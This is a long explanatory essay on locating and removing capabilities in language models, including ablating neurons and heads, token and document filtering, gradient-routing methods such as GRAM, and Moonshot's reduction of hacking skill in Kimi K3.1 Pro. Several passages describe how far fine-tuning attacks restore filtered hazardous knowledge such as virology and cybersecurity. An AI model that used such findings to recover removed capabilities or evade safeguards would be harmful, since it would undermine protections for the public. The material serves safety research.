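### Misleading a neuron and removing it

In the main experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with ones from a prompt that had a different right answer. This is harsher than removing the neurons, because it pushes the model towards a mistake. When the team repeated the test on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two milder replacements, the losses on other tasks in the same domain were much smaller.

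| Domain | Activation from the alternative prompt | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The damage stayed selective with all three replacements, which supports the claim that the domains are partly separate. But setting the neurons to zero, as a designer would to delete them, lowered scores on other formal tasks by only about 6 points, so the model kept most of its formal reasoning.

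Removing more neurons weakens the ability further, but it also makes the damage less selective. With the harsher replacement, removing the top 0.05% of neurons lowered Qwen2.5-32B's scores by an average of 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 points in other domains. Removing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. A designer could also combine the lists from all the tasks in a domain, which would probably remove more of the ability than a list from one task does. The rubber band example used such a combined list, but one answer isn't enough to tell how much reasoning was left.

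### Five attention heads

Some abilities depend on far fewer parts. Besides neurons, a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. In "Anna lost her keys", for example, a head might pass information from "Anna" to "her". In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that particular abilities depend on. They set a head's output to zero, so their results show the effect of actually removing it.

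Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models Bair and colleagues studied, has 1,024 attention heads. Choosing five heads one at a time, by testing the removal of each and selecting the one whose removal does the most damage, would take 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues removed random groups of heads instead. Suppose that removing heads A and B together lowers a score by 40 points, removing B and C also lowers it by 40, and removing A and C changes nothing. If the effects add up, B is responsible for all the damage. A statistical method called the lasso can make the same kind of inference for a thousand heads by favouring solutions in which few heads matter. It needed only 100 to 200 evaluations in most cases.

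Removing the top five mathematics heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school arithmetic problems by 40.6 points and its average on four general benchmarks by 1.0. Across the six models, the loss in mathematics ranged from 22.8 to 60.5 points. Removing five other heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 80 points on prompts that call for swearing. Programming was harder to remove from this model, with a loss of only 11.7 points. Removing mathematics heads found using word problems also lowered the score on plain sums by 60.2 points.

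This is the best evidence so far that someone can remove much of a chosen ability from an ordinary trained model with little damage to its other abilities. The heads' function is less clear. Two of them accounted for most of the lost arithmetic ability in Llama-3.1-8B, and earlier researchers had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. They may only pass the numbers to whatever part adds them. In preliminary tests, Bair and colleagues also kept a task's own heads and removed most of the others, and the model did poorly, so although the heads are necessary for arithmetic, they don't perform it by themselves.

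Testing only mathematics can make a head look specialized for mathematics when it isn't. For example, removing another head, in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered the model's scores by 81.3 points in mathematics, 63.4 in programming and 37.9 in general ability, and the model often repeated itself.

Bair and colleagues also looked for the heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method lowered scores on tests of this knowledge by much. In two smaller models, removing a single head lowered them to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. But scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test in the same format, also fell to 25%, while other abilities survived. The models had probably lost a way of answering multiple-choice questions, and may still have had the hazardous knowledge.

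The team reports that larger models tend to confine abilities to specialised heads more strongly. If so, removing an ability should become easier as models grow, but the arithmetic results don't consistently support this. Removing five heads lowered the Qwen models' arithmetic scores by 31.7 points at 3 billion weights, 60.5 at 7 billion and 23.3 at 14 billion. All the models in these studies are far smaller or older than the leading systems of late 2026.

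### Heads that make a task worse

Removing a part can also improve an ability. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (October 2026), Nguyen, Bair and Kolter searched three small models for attention heads whose removal would raise a score. They tried removing each head alone, took the ten most promising, tried every combination of up to three, and then tested the best combination on fresh questions. Scores rose in all 12 pairings of model and task. The biggest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5% without further training. Most of the other gains were between 1 and 3 points.

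Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on two conflicting tasks. Suppose a clue *U* is always +1 or −1. In task A, the network should ignore the clue. In task B, it should add 2*U* to its answer. If the network adds *wU* in both tasks, its average squared error is *w*² on task A and (2 − *w*)² on task B. The total is smallest when *w* = 1, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. If one head supplies all of *wU*, removing it sets *w* to 0, so the error on task A drops to 0 and the error on task B rises to 4.

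The network in this example has been trained as well as possible for the two tasks together, yet deleting a head improves one of them. Nguyen and colleagues prove that ordinary training can put the conflicting clue into particular heads in a simplified attention model. They do not claim this explains why SmolLM3 got better at arithmetic. If it does, leaving out one capability might strengthen another, and a designer who removes a head to improve arithmetic should check which task the head was helping.

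### The Donkey Kong transistors

Neuroscientists have long studied brains by looking for parts whose loss disrupts a task, and Han's web page *Mechanistic Science of AI* describes applying neuroscience methods to language models. These methods are hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the right answer, so Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried them on a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console and treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

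"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment on a simulated chip that ran three video games. The researchers switched off one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Switching off any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and switching off any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two games. Some stopped only one, such as Donkey Kong, and a neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that those transistors were specific to that game.

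The transistors that *Donkey Kong* needs aren't specific to that game. They belong to simple circuits, such as those that add two binary digits, and any program may use them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which applies this lesson to AI models, explains that one game happens to use a circuit that another game doesn't. Other games might well need the same transistor, so it isn't the mechanism of *Donkey Kong* even though the game can't run without it.

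Several other methods did no better. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although none was directly responsible for it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections but missed an obvious one. The researchers had perfect data, including the complete wiring diagram, so more data would not have helped.

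Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, doubted that the chip was a fair test. In Live Science's *'Donkey Kong' Smashes Neuroscientists in Thought Experiment*, he argued that brains and microprocessors are completely different kinds of computer, so it is unsurprising that they need different methods. An engineer's logic analyser works very well on a chip but would fail completely on a brain. This is a reasonable defence of neuroscience as a whole, but the mistake about the transistors doesn't depend on chips resembling brains. It can arise in any system where tasks share general-purpose parts and the investigator has tested only a few tasks.

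Han and colleagues have stronger evidence than three video games could provide, because they used 46 tasks and tested each list of neurons on tasks they hadn't used to choose it. Their pairs of prompts also partly meet Jonas and Kording's suggestion that damage would be more informative if the processor could be made to repeat a single operation. A neuron that matters for Python, syllogisms and long division but hardly matters for grammar is more specific than a Donkey Kong transistor. But the ablation doesn't show whether the neuron calculates anything or merely passes on a number.

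### What it would take to find the carrying

*Causal Abstraction* gives a formal reason for this limit. An ablation tests a simple model of the network, with an input, an output, and a switch for the ablated part. The model represents whether the part is working but not what it does.

To learn what a part of a network does, a researcher has to propose a function for it and predict the particular wrong answer that changing it will produce. Suppose a neuron seems to carry the 1 in column addition. The sum 27 + 15 requires a carry and 21 + 15 doesn't. If the researcher transplants the neuron's activation from the first sum into the second, the network should answer 46 instead of 36. An answer of 46 would be good evidence that the neuron carries the 1, especially if the same happened with many other sums. An answer of 93 would show only that the neuron affects the answer. Van Bree's test of understanding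 requires this kind of controlled change.

Even when the question is only which parts matter, ablation can mislead if the damage is too general. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes an ablation that made models extremely bad at predicting text. The models also got worse at predicting brain activity, but that might have been a side effect of the general collapse. The paper recommends removing different amounts, and comparing ablations that harm general performance equally but affect different parts.

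The damage may also be too small, because other parts compensate for the missing one. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers. A part can therefore contribute to an ability even if removing it changes nothing. This is the more dangerous error for a designer, because an unnoticed backup could preserve a capability that was supposedly deleted.

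### How readable single neurons are

Finding a mechanism would be easier if each neuron had a function that people could describe. For several years, many researchers thought that most neurons did not. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. One common explanation is that a network has to represent more things than it has neurons, so during training those things come to share neurons.

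Researchers responded by building a second network called a sparse autoencoder. It translates the activity of a group of neurons into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then tries to reconstruct the original activity from them. Ideally, the neuron with six phrases would be replaced by six features with one phrase each. The results disappointed some of the method's users. AI Frontiers reports that Google DeepMind deprioritized sparse autoencoders in March 2025, and that the autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

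Opinion about neurons then shifted in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's workings in terms of neurons was as sparse as one in terms of sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), arguing that individual neurons are mostly understandable. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. The estimate treats positive and negative activations separately, so a neuron can mean one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Like the word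 "bank", a neuron might have several meanings across many texts but be unambiguous in almost every one.

These findings are encouraging for anyone who wants to know what each part of a network does, but they don't imply that each capability has its own parts. Every transistor in the Atari processor has one well-defined job that engineers can describe exactly, yet there is no transistor whose removal would leave a console that plays every game except *Donkey Kong*. Similarly, a neuron that reliably detects French may also help with translation and with questions about geography and cooking.

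### How much anyone can explain

AI Frontiers argues that explaining models part by part is probably hopeless. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, but a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. The LessWrong reply about Word and TeX made a similar point about writing a mind by hand. A shorter explanation has to leave something out, probably the rare cases, where many of the dangers are.

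The argument is convincing against a short explanation that could replace the model, but a designer often needs much less. A designer who knows that "this head attends to the first number in a sum" knows where to intervene, even though nobody could rebuild the head from that description. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a head that fetches numbers in every test might do something else in a contract or a poem. AI Frontiers describes a 2021 case in which researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that responded most strongly to sentences with a clear pattern. The pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences.

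AI Frontiers also judged the field by its record and called the returns "roughly nonexistent". One of its examples was a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the parts of a model with 70 billion weights that were involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's behaviour. By 2026, Han and colleagues could analyse dozens of tasks in larger models with one automated procedure, and Bair and colleagues could find important heads with a hundred evaluations. Finding the parts that matter for an ability now takes much less work, but progress in explaining what they compute has been slower. The two arithmetic heads are unusual in having even a partial explanation.

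The leading laboratories have adjusted their goals. A Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and turned to work it could test on current ones (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team announced that it was also turning towards nearer-term safety work. Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the new work should be able to produce useful results within 18 months.

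Both teams still look inside models. According to Lindsey, translating a network's internal activity into ordinary text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it runs in production on such tools. A translation could show that a model is thinking about a password, but not, by itself, how the model came to think of it or what else would break if someone removed the neurons involved. It is therefore more useful for supervising a capability than for leaving it out of a model. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

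## Choosing capabilities during training

Bair and colleagues searched for arithmetic in models that had already learned it. Developers can also act earlier by sorting the training data and controlling what the network learns from each part.

The first step is to divide capabilities into a retain set, which the network should have, and a forget set, which it should lack. The word "forget" is slightly misleading, because with the simplest method the network never learns the material.

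### Filtering documents

In data filtering, developers remove unwanted material before training begins. A classifier, a small trained program, scores every document for how likely it is to concern the forget set, and the developers discard everything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the unwanted documents but also discards more harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous material. Only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, so the developers would lose over 8% of their training data.

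Filtering can nevertheless work well. O'Brien and colleagues, who built that classifier, also trained a model with 6.9 billion weights on filtered data. People can try to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning such a model on the subject that was filtered out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that the filtered model resisted this ten times as well as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training.

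Filtering out whole documents is imprecise, however. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which quoted a sentence or two of French. The model learned basic French from these quotations. A developer who wanted a model without French would have had to discard many English pages to remove a few French sentences.

### Labelling single tokens

Rathi and Radford therefore filter tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge (the forget set) instead. The models were supposed to keep biology, which shares much of medicine's vocabulary.

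Rathi and Radford labeled every token in a body of text using a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the open model Gemma 2 9B.

1. A language model wrote a short description of each of the autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features, and another language model picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had 600.
2. They ran sample documents through Gemma and marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active (four standard deviations above average).
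3. They then marked any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
4. They trained a probe on 8.2 million labelled tokens, half of them medical. It reads the internal activity of two small language models, one of which processes the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides determine whether "virus" belongs to medicine or to computing.
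5. The probe labelled the full training data.

The sparse autoencoder comes from research on how networks work, but Rathi and Radford used it like a dictionary, to look up what a word is about. It didn't show how a network answers a medical question, and they didn't need to know that. They applied it only to a sample of the training data because running it on all the data would have taken too much compute, and because simple probes classify text better.

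They also built a document classifier for comparison, which did slightly better at its own task, with an F1 score of 0.941 against 0.894 for the token classifier. F1 combines the share of unwanted items caught with the share of flagged items that were unwanted. Any advantage of token filtering is therefore unlikely to come from more accurate labels.

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the labels. Suppose the training data contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", and the probe has marked "inserted the catheter". With loss masking, the network still reads those three words, but the software ignores the network's errors in predicting them, so they contribute no gradient of their own. With removal, the software also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the network has to predict "before lunch" without seeing the marked words. Loss masking keeps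 the sentence coherent, but the network may still learn something about catheters from predicting the words that follow.

### What the filtered models learned about medicine

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured their loss, the average error in predicting text, on medical articles. They found that a model trained on unfiltered text would need about 1/7,000 as much computation to reach the same loss as the largest model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much to match the largest model trained with document filtering. Both methods worked better on larger models.

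The exact figure of 7,000 is uncertain because it apparently comes from extending a trend line. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more data, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of weights, and their largest model used about 870 times as much as their smallest. An ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would therefore be smaller than any they trained. It is safer to conclude that token removal did far more damage than document filtering.

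Loss on medical text also favours masking, because masking interferes directly with how the network learns to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, but no worse in physics, engineering or the humanities. On open-ended health questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less likely, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

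Rathi and Radford tested how easily someone could restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning each model on medical articles until it matched the unfiltered model. For comparison, they used a leading method of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a network after training. At 1.8 billion weights, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as much text after token removal as after unlearning, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

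A model can learn to refuse medical questions even when medical knowledge has been filtered out of its training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the other questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model with token removal learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than learning what medicine is. However, filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could teach such a model to refuse medicine as a whole but would have trouble teaching it to refuse neurology alone.

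### Selective Gradient Masking

Filtering fails when the labels miss something, because the network still learns from an unlabelled page about viruses. Shilov and colleagues address this with Selective Gradient Masking, a newer version of the gradient routing that Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. Gradient routing directs what a network learns from chosen data into chosen parts of the network, so that developers can remove those parts later. Selective Gradient Masking keeps the unwanted text in the training data and confines most of what the network learns from it to those parts.

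The unwanted capability in the first test was Spanish. Shilov and colleagues trained a network with 64 million weights on short children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. The training software then treated each story according to its label.

| Label | While the network reads the story | Weights that change |
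|---|---|---|
| Spanish | The whole network is active | Only the reserved ones |
| English | The reserved part is switched off | Only the others |
| None | The whole network is active | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero, which removed most of the Spanish.

The rule for English stories avoids the problem Brown and VanLehn found when they deleted subtraction rules. Throughout training, the rest of the network learns to work without the reserved part, so it doesn't come to depend on that part. The software applies this rule to only a quarter of the English stories and leaves the rest unlabelled, to imitate a classifier whose confidence is often low.

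The row for unlabelled stories shows why the method has an advantage over filtering. Once the labelled stories have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the size of the gradients in each part of the network. They then hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories. Whenever any labels were missing, their network lost more Spanish than one trained on filtered data, although its English was slightly worse. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as they enlarged the network from 8 million to 64 million weights.

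Stories in two languages are an easy case, because few words belong to both. For a harder test, Shilov and colleagues used Selective Gradient Masking to try to leave biology out of a network with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia with labels from an ordinary classifier. They compared it with two networks trained on filtered data, one without the biology articles and the other also without those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, Selective Gradient Masking left the network knowing less biology than either filter did. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%.

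The removed biology knowledge was also hard to restore. An attacker would need to train the network on about 92 million tokens of biology text to bring it back to the level of an ordinary one, the same amount as with the stricter filter. The looser filter required 85 million tokens, and unlearning only 13 million. A network that was trained on the biology articles and then lost the reserved part was about as hard to retrain as one that was never trained on them.

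### Several profiles from one training run

Biologists need virology to make vaccines, but someone else could misuse it to make a weapon. A developer may therefore want to give a vaccine laboratory a model that knows virology and give the public one that doesn't. With data filtering, each capability profile requires a separate training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that produces all the profiles in one run.

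GRAM changes the part of each layer that contains the neurons. An ordinary network has one block of neurons there. GRAM keeps one large block, the core, and adds a small module for each restricted subject. If *h*ᵢₙ is the list of numbers that enters the layer and *E*ᵢ is what module *i* computes from it, the output is

*h*ₒᵤₜ = Σ *m*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*h*ᵢₙ),

where *m*ᵢ is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The core is number 1 and is always on. With four restricted subjects, the setting (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) gives a model with only the first of them, and (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives a model with none. If the core contributes 2.0 to one of the output numbers and the virology module 0.5, the layer passes on 2.5 with virology switched on and 2.0 with it off.

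Two rules govern training.

1. When the network reads general text, the core learns from it. Some of the time, the software also switches on one module at random and lets it learn too, so that the core works well both with and without the modules.
2. When the network reads text on a restricted subject, the core and that subject's module are both active. The module always learns, but the core learns only some of the time.

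The second rule is looser than the one in Selective Gradient Masking, where labelled Spanish never changes the shared weights. In GRAM's first experiment, 30% of the restricted lessons reached the core, and in a later one 50% did. Roland and colleagues treat this probability as an adjustable setting. Raising it makes the network better at the restricted subject when the module is on, but the network also retains more of the subject when the module is off.

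Unlike the experts in Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, GRAM's modules exist from the first step of pretraining, so they inherit nothing from an earlier model. The label on the data determines which module is active during training, and the developer chooses which modules to use after training. GRAM also has no router that learns where to send each word.

### The compute ratio

Losses on virology and on children's stories aren't comparable, because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss on each subject falls. For any other model, they find how many training steps the ordinary model took to reach the same loss, then divide that by the total number of steps in the ordinary model's run.

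Suppose the ordinary model has a loss of 2.26 on virology after 30% of its training and 2.00 at the end. Another model with a loss of 2.26 then has a compute ratio of 0.3. A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as the ordinary one, and a ratio near 0 means it has learned almost nothing about the subject.

Networks learn quickly at first and slowly later, so a fairly high ratio can correspond to a very small difference in loss. On a typical learning curve through the two points in this example, a loss of 2.05 would already give a ratio of about 0.77. Rathi and Radford's figure of 7,000 uses the same idea but inverts the ratio. It also compares models of different sizes, whereas Roland and colleagues compare stages in the training of one model, so the two studies' numbers can't be compared directly.

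### Stories about aliens and deadlines

Roland and colleagues first tested GRAM on two million computer-written children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. They restricted the first four in alphabetical order: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one without any of the four topics and one for each topic by itself. They also tried an unlearning method and LoRA, a simpler alternative in which developers train a model on general data alone, freeze it, then train a small set of add-on weights for each restricted topic.

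| Method | General topics | Restricted topics kept | Restricted topics removed | Removed topics after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA add-ons | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to matching filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. Brief fine-tuning restored nearly everything that unlearning had removed. The LoRA models scored lower on the removed topics, but they were also weaker on general topics, so part of their apparent success came from learning less of everything.

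The removed topics still score 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. A model that had never read a story about aliens predicted such stories about as well as an ordinary model three-quarters of the way through training. This makes sense because most of what a model needs to predict a children's story is simple English and a sense of how such stories usually go, which it can learn from the other 44 topics. Saying that GRAM "removed" alien encounters could easily suggest a much larger gap.

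DEMix, another method in the comparison, shows why the shared core matters. It gives every subject its own module of equal size and has no core that is always active. It scored only 0.25 on general topics and 0.18 on the restricted topics it was supposed to keep. Roland and colleagues attribute the low scores to each module having to learn basic language for itself from a small share of the data. Giving each capability its own part without a shared core can evidently hurt performance, since most capabilities depend on common foundations.

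GRAM also worked with up to 20 restricted topics. As the number grew, the model did slightly better on the removed topics, but it still did clearly worse on them than on the topics it was supposed to keep.

### Virology, hacking, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used models with 800 million weights and four real domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The training data contained about 40 million tokens for each domain and 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. Roland and colleagues included ordinary scientific papers in the general data so that a model wouldn't get better at virology just by learning how papers are laid out.

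GRAM again closely matched filtering on the general data, the kept domains and the removed domains. To test how easily an attacker could restore a removed domain, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from it. Unlearning had lowered the scores sharply, but this fine-tuning reversed most of the drop. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues describe the attack as limited and expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

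The LoRA add-ons did about as well as GRAM here. A developer could therefore get this result by training on general text and attaching the restricted knowledge afterwards, which is a much more familiar procedure than routing gradients from the start of pretraining. Roland and colleagues point out that their experiment suited LoRA, because the restricted data was small and the models read it only once.

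GRAM did better than the add-ons when a customer needed several domains together. Switching on all four modules didn't harm performance, even though the network had never trained in that configuration, whereas switching on all four add-ons generally harmed it. Four modules can be combined into 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. The reported saving is fivefold because the comparison covered only five profiles.

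GRAM also did better when half of the training data had no labels. The removed domains then scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and LoRA. This is because unlabelled virology papers mostly train the virology module, the same effect that Shilov and colleagues found with Spanish.

That comparison is rather unfair to filtering, however, because the filter treated every unlabelled document as general text. A developer with labels for half of the data would more likely train a classifier on that half and use it to label the rest, as Rathi and Radford did with a far smaller labelled sample. They also found that even a poor classifier can filter effectively if developers lower its threshold and accept losing more harmless text. The Wikipedia experiment is better evidence for gradient routing, since its labels came from a real classifier and the method still beat both filters.

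Roland and colleagues finally trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, that kept virology and left out the other three domains. The gap between removed and retained domains grew with size, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject and so lose more when it is missing. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. At 5 billion weights, GRAM's score on virology was also oddly high, which they attribute to a training setting. The trend is encouraging, but the largest open models are more than 500 times the size of the largest model they trained.

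### Kimi K3.1 Pro

One of those large models is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October 2026. It has nearly 3 trillion weights, and anyone can now download it. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during development, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the model's general data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The company removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

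Moonshot also trained a version without removing the cyberattack material. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on the company's test of exploiting real flaws. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3.

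This effect is much smaller than the one in the experiments on medicine. One possible reason is that Moonshot AI filtered only the later stages of training, whereas Rathi and Radford filtered from the beginning. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so it kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security in pretraining.

The other reason is that hacking depends heavily on skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. In each task, the model receives a program's source code, a short hint and the finished program, and has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Much of this work is reading code closely, guessing where it will break and testing the guess, as any good programmer does when fixing a bug. A model may therefore be able to invent an exploit it has never read about, whereas it can't work out the treatment for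 leishmaniasis from general knowledge if it has never read about the disease. Soar could likewise work out a rule again after it was deleted.

Nobody has separated these two explanations. To do so, Moonshot would have to filter the pretraining data as well and train a model of the same size from scratch. If that model still solved most of the tasks, the overlap with ordinary programming would be the likely cause.

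Moonshot may still have achieved what it wanted. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The released model remained behind the best closed models, and Constantin reports that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored higher on the same test, at 85.7%. Moonshot's aim is sensible for one company among many, but far weaker than building a machine that can't hack.

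### Subjects and faculties

All of these methods require labelled data but no account of how the capability works. A developer who uses GRAM knows what the virology module is for from the text used to train it. This is enough to switch virology off, but it doesn't help with finer distinctions. To keep what a vaccine laboratory needs and remove what a weapon maker needs, the developer would have to label the two kinds of text separately, and much of the text would belong to both. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate capabilities that overlap this much.

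The methods have also worked mainly on things that a labeller can easily recognise in a text. These include bodies of knowledge, such as medicine and virology, and things closer to skills, such as Spanish and Lisp. Planning is harder to label because it appears in recipes, legal arguments, chess commentaries, computer programs and novels, usually without the word "plan". If developers removed only project management handbooks, the model would lack some vocabulary but would probably still learn to plan from the remaining texts. Removing every text in which someone pursues a goal in several steps would leave little to train on.

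Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier finds tokens that contain medical knowledge, while their goal is to remove the tokens that make the model better at medicine. The two groups overlap enough for the method to work, but some text improves an ability without mentioning it. For a faculty such as planning or theory of mind, the overlap could be very small, and a developer would first have to find out what kind of experience produces the faculty.

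Stephanie Chan's experiments come closest to such a finding, since they traced learning from examples to rare and repeated words in the training data. A developer could in principle weaken this ability by changing those features. But nearly every document has both, so the developer would have to rewrite the data until it no longer resembled ordinary language.

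## Using an explanation to steer or edit a network

A network often learns several things from a single text, and a label on the text can't separate them. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Nick Cammarata works, hopes to separate them inside the network while it trains. Thomas McGrath calls this "intentional design" in Goodfire's February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Intentional design tests the value of explanations more directly than data filtering does, because a developer has to know what some parts of the network represent before choosing what it learns.

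### Arithmetic in pirate speech

McGrath's example is a text in which a model does simple arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate all the time. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the gradient and see the separate lessons.

1. The autoencoder gives each feature a direction, which is a list of numbers describing a pattern in the network's internal activity.
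2. The software multiplies this list by the gradient, number by number, and adds up the results. If the direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the gradient is (0.5, 1.0), the total is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0.
3. It multiplies the total by how active the feature is at that point in the text, then averages over the whole text.
4. Another AI model has already labelled each feature in words, so the developer can read which features the text would change most.

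The list for the pirate text includes arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". A developer could keep the arithmetic and reject the rest. McGrath imagines that a language model with a written set of principles might eventually make this choice for every training text.

The pirate text is an illustration, and McGrath grants that developers could solve the problem more simply, for example by writing arithmetic solutions in ordinary English. Intentional design is attractive because it would need no new data. McGrath says Goodfire's current techniques can shape only relatively simple behaviours. In its 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire hoped for "surgical edits" to models but also conceded that success wasn't guaranteed.

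### Why deleting the unwanted direction fails

McGrath says that trying to reject pirate speech by deleting its direction from every gradient eventually fails, because the network learns to express the same thing in another way.

For example, suppose a network has two routes to pirate speech. Let *a* be the strength of the route that the autoencoder has found and *b* the strength of another that nobody has labelled. Both start at 0. A total of 1 fits the training texts best, so the error is (1 − *a* − *b*)². If the software blocks every change to *a*, gradient descent still raises *b* to 1. The network learns to talk like a pirate anyway, and the developer no longer knows which part is responsible.

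A better method is to supply the pirate speech from outside during training. If the software adds 1 to the total, the error is (1 − *a* − *b* − 1)², which is already zero when *a* and *b* are both 0, so training doesn't strengthen either route. After training, the software stops adding the 1, and the network talks normally. The title of *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with McGrath and Dan Balsam, refers to this principle. "Backprop" is the procedure that calculates gradients, and a large network has so many weights that training can usually work around a blocked one.

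### Predicting what data will teach

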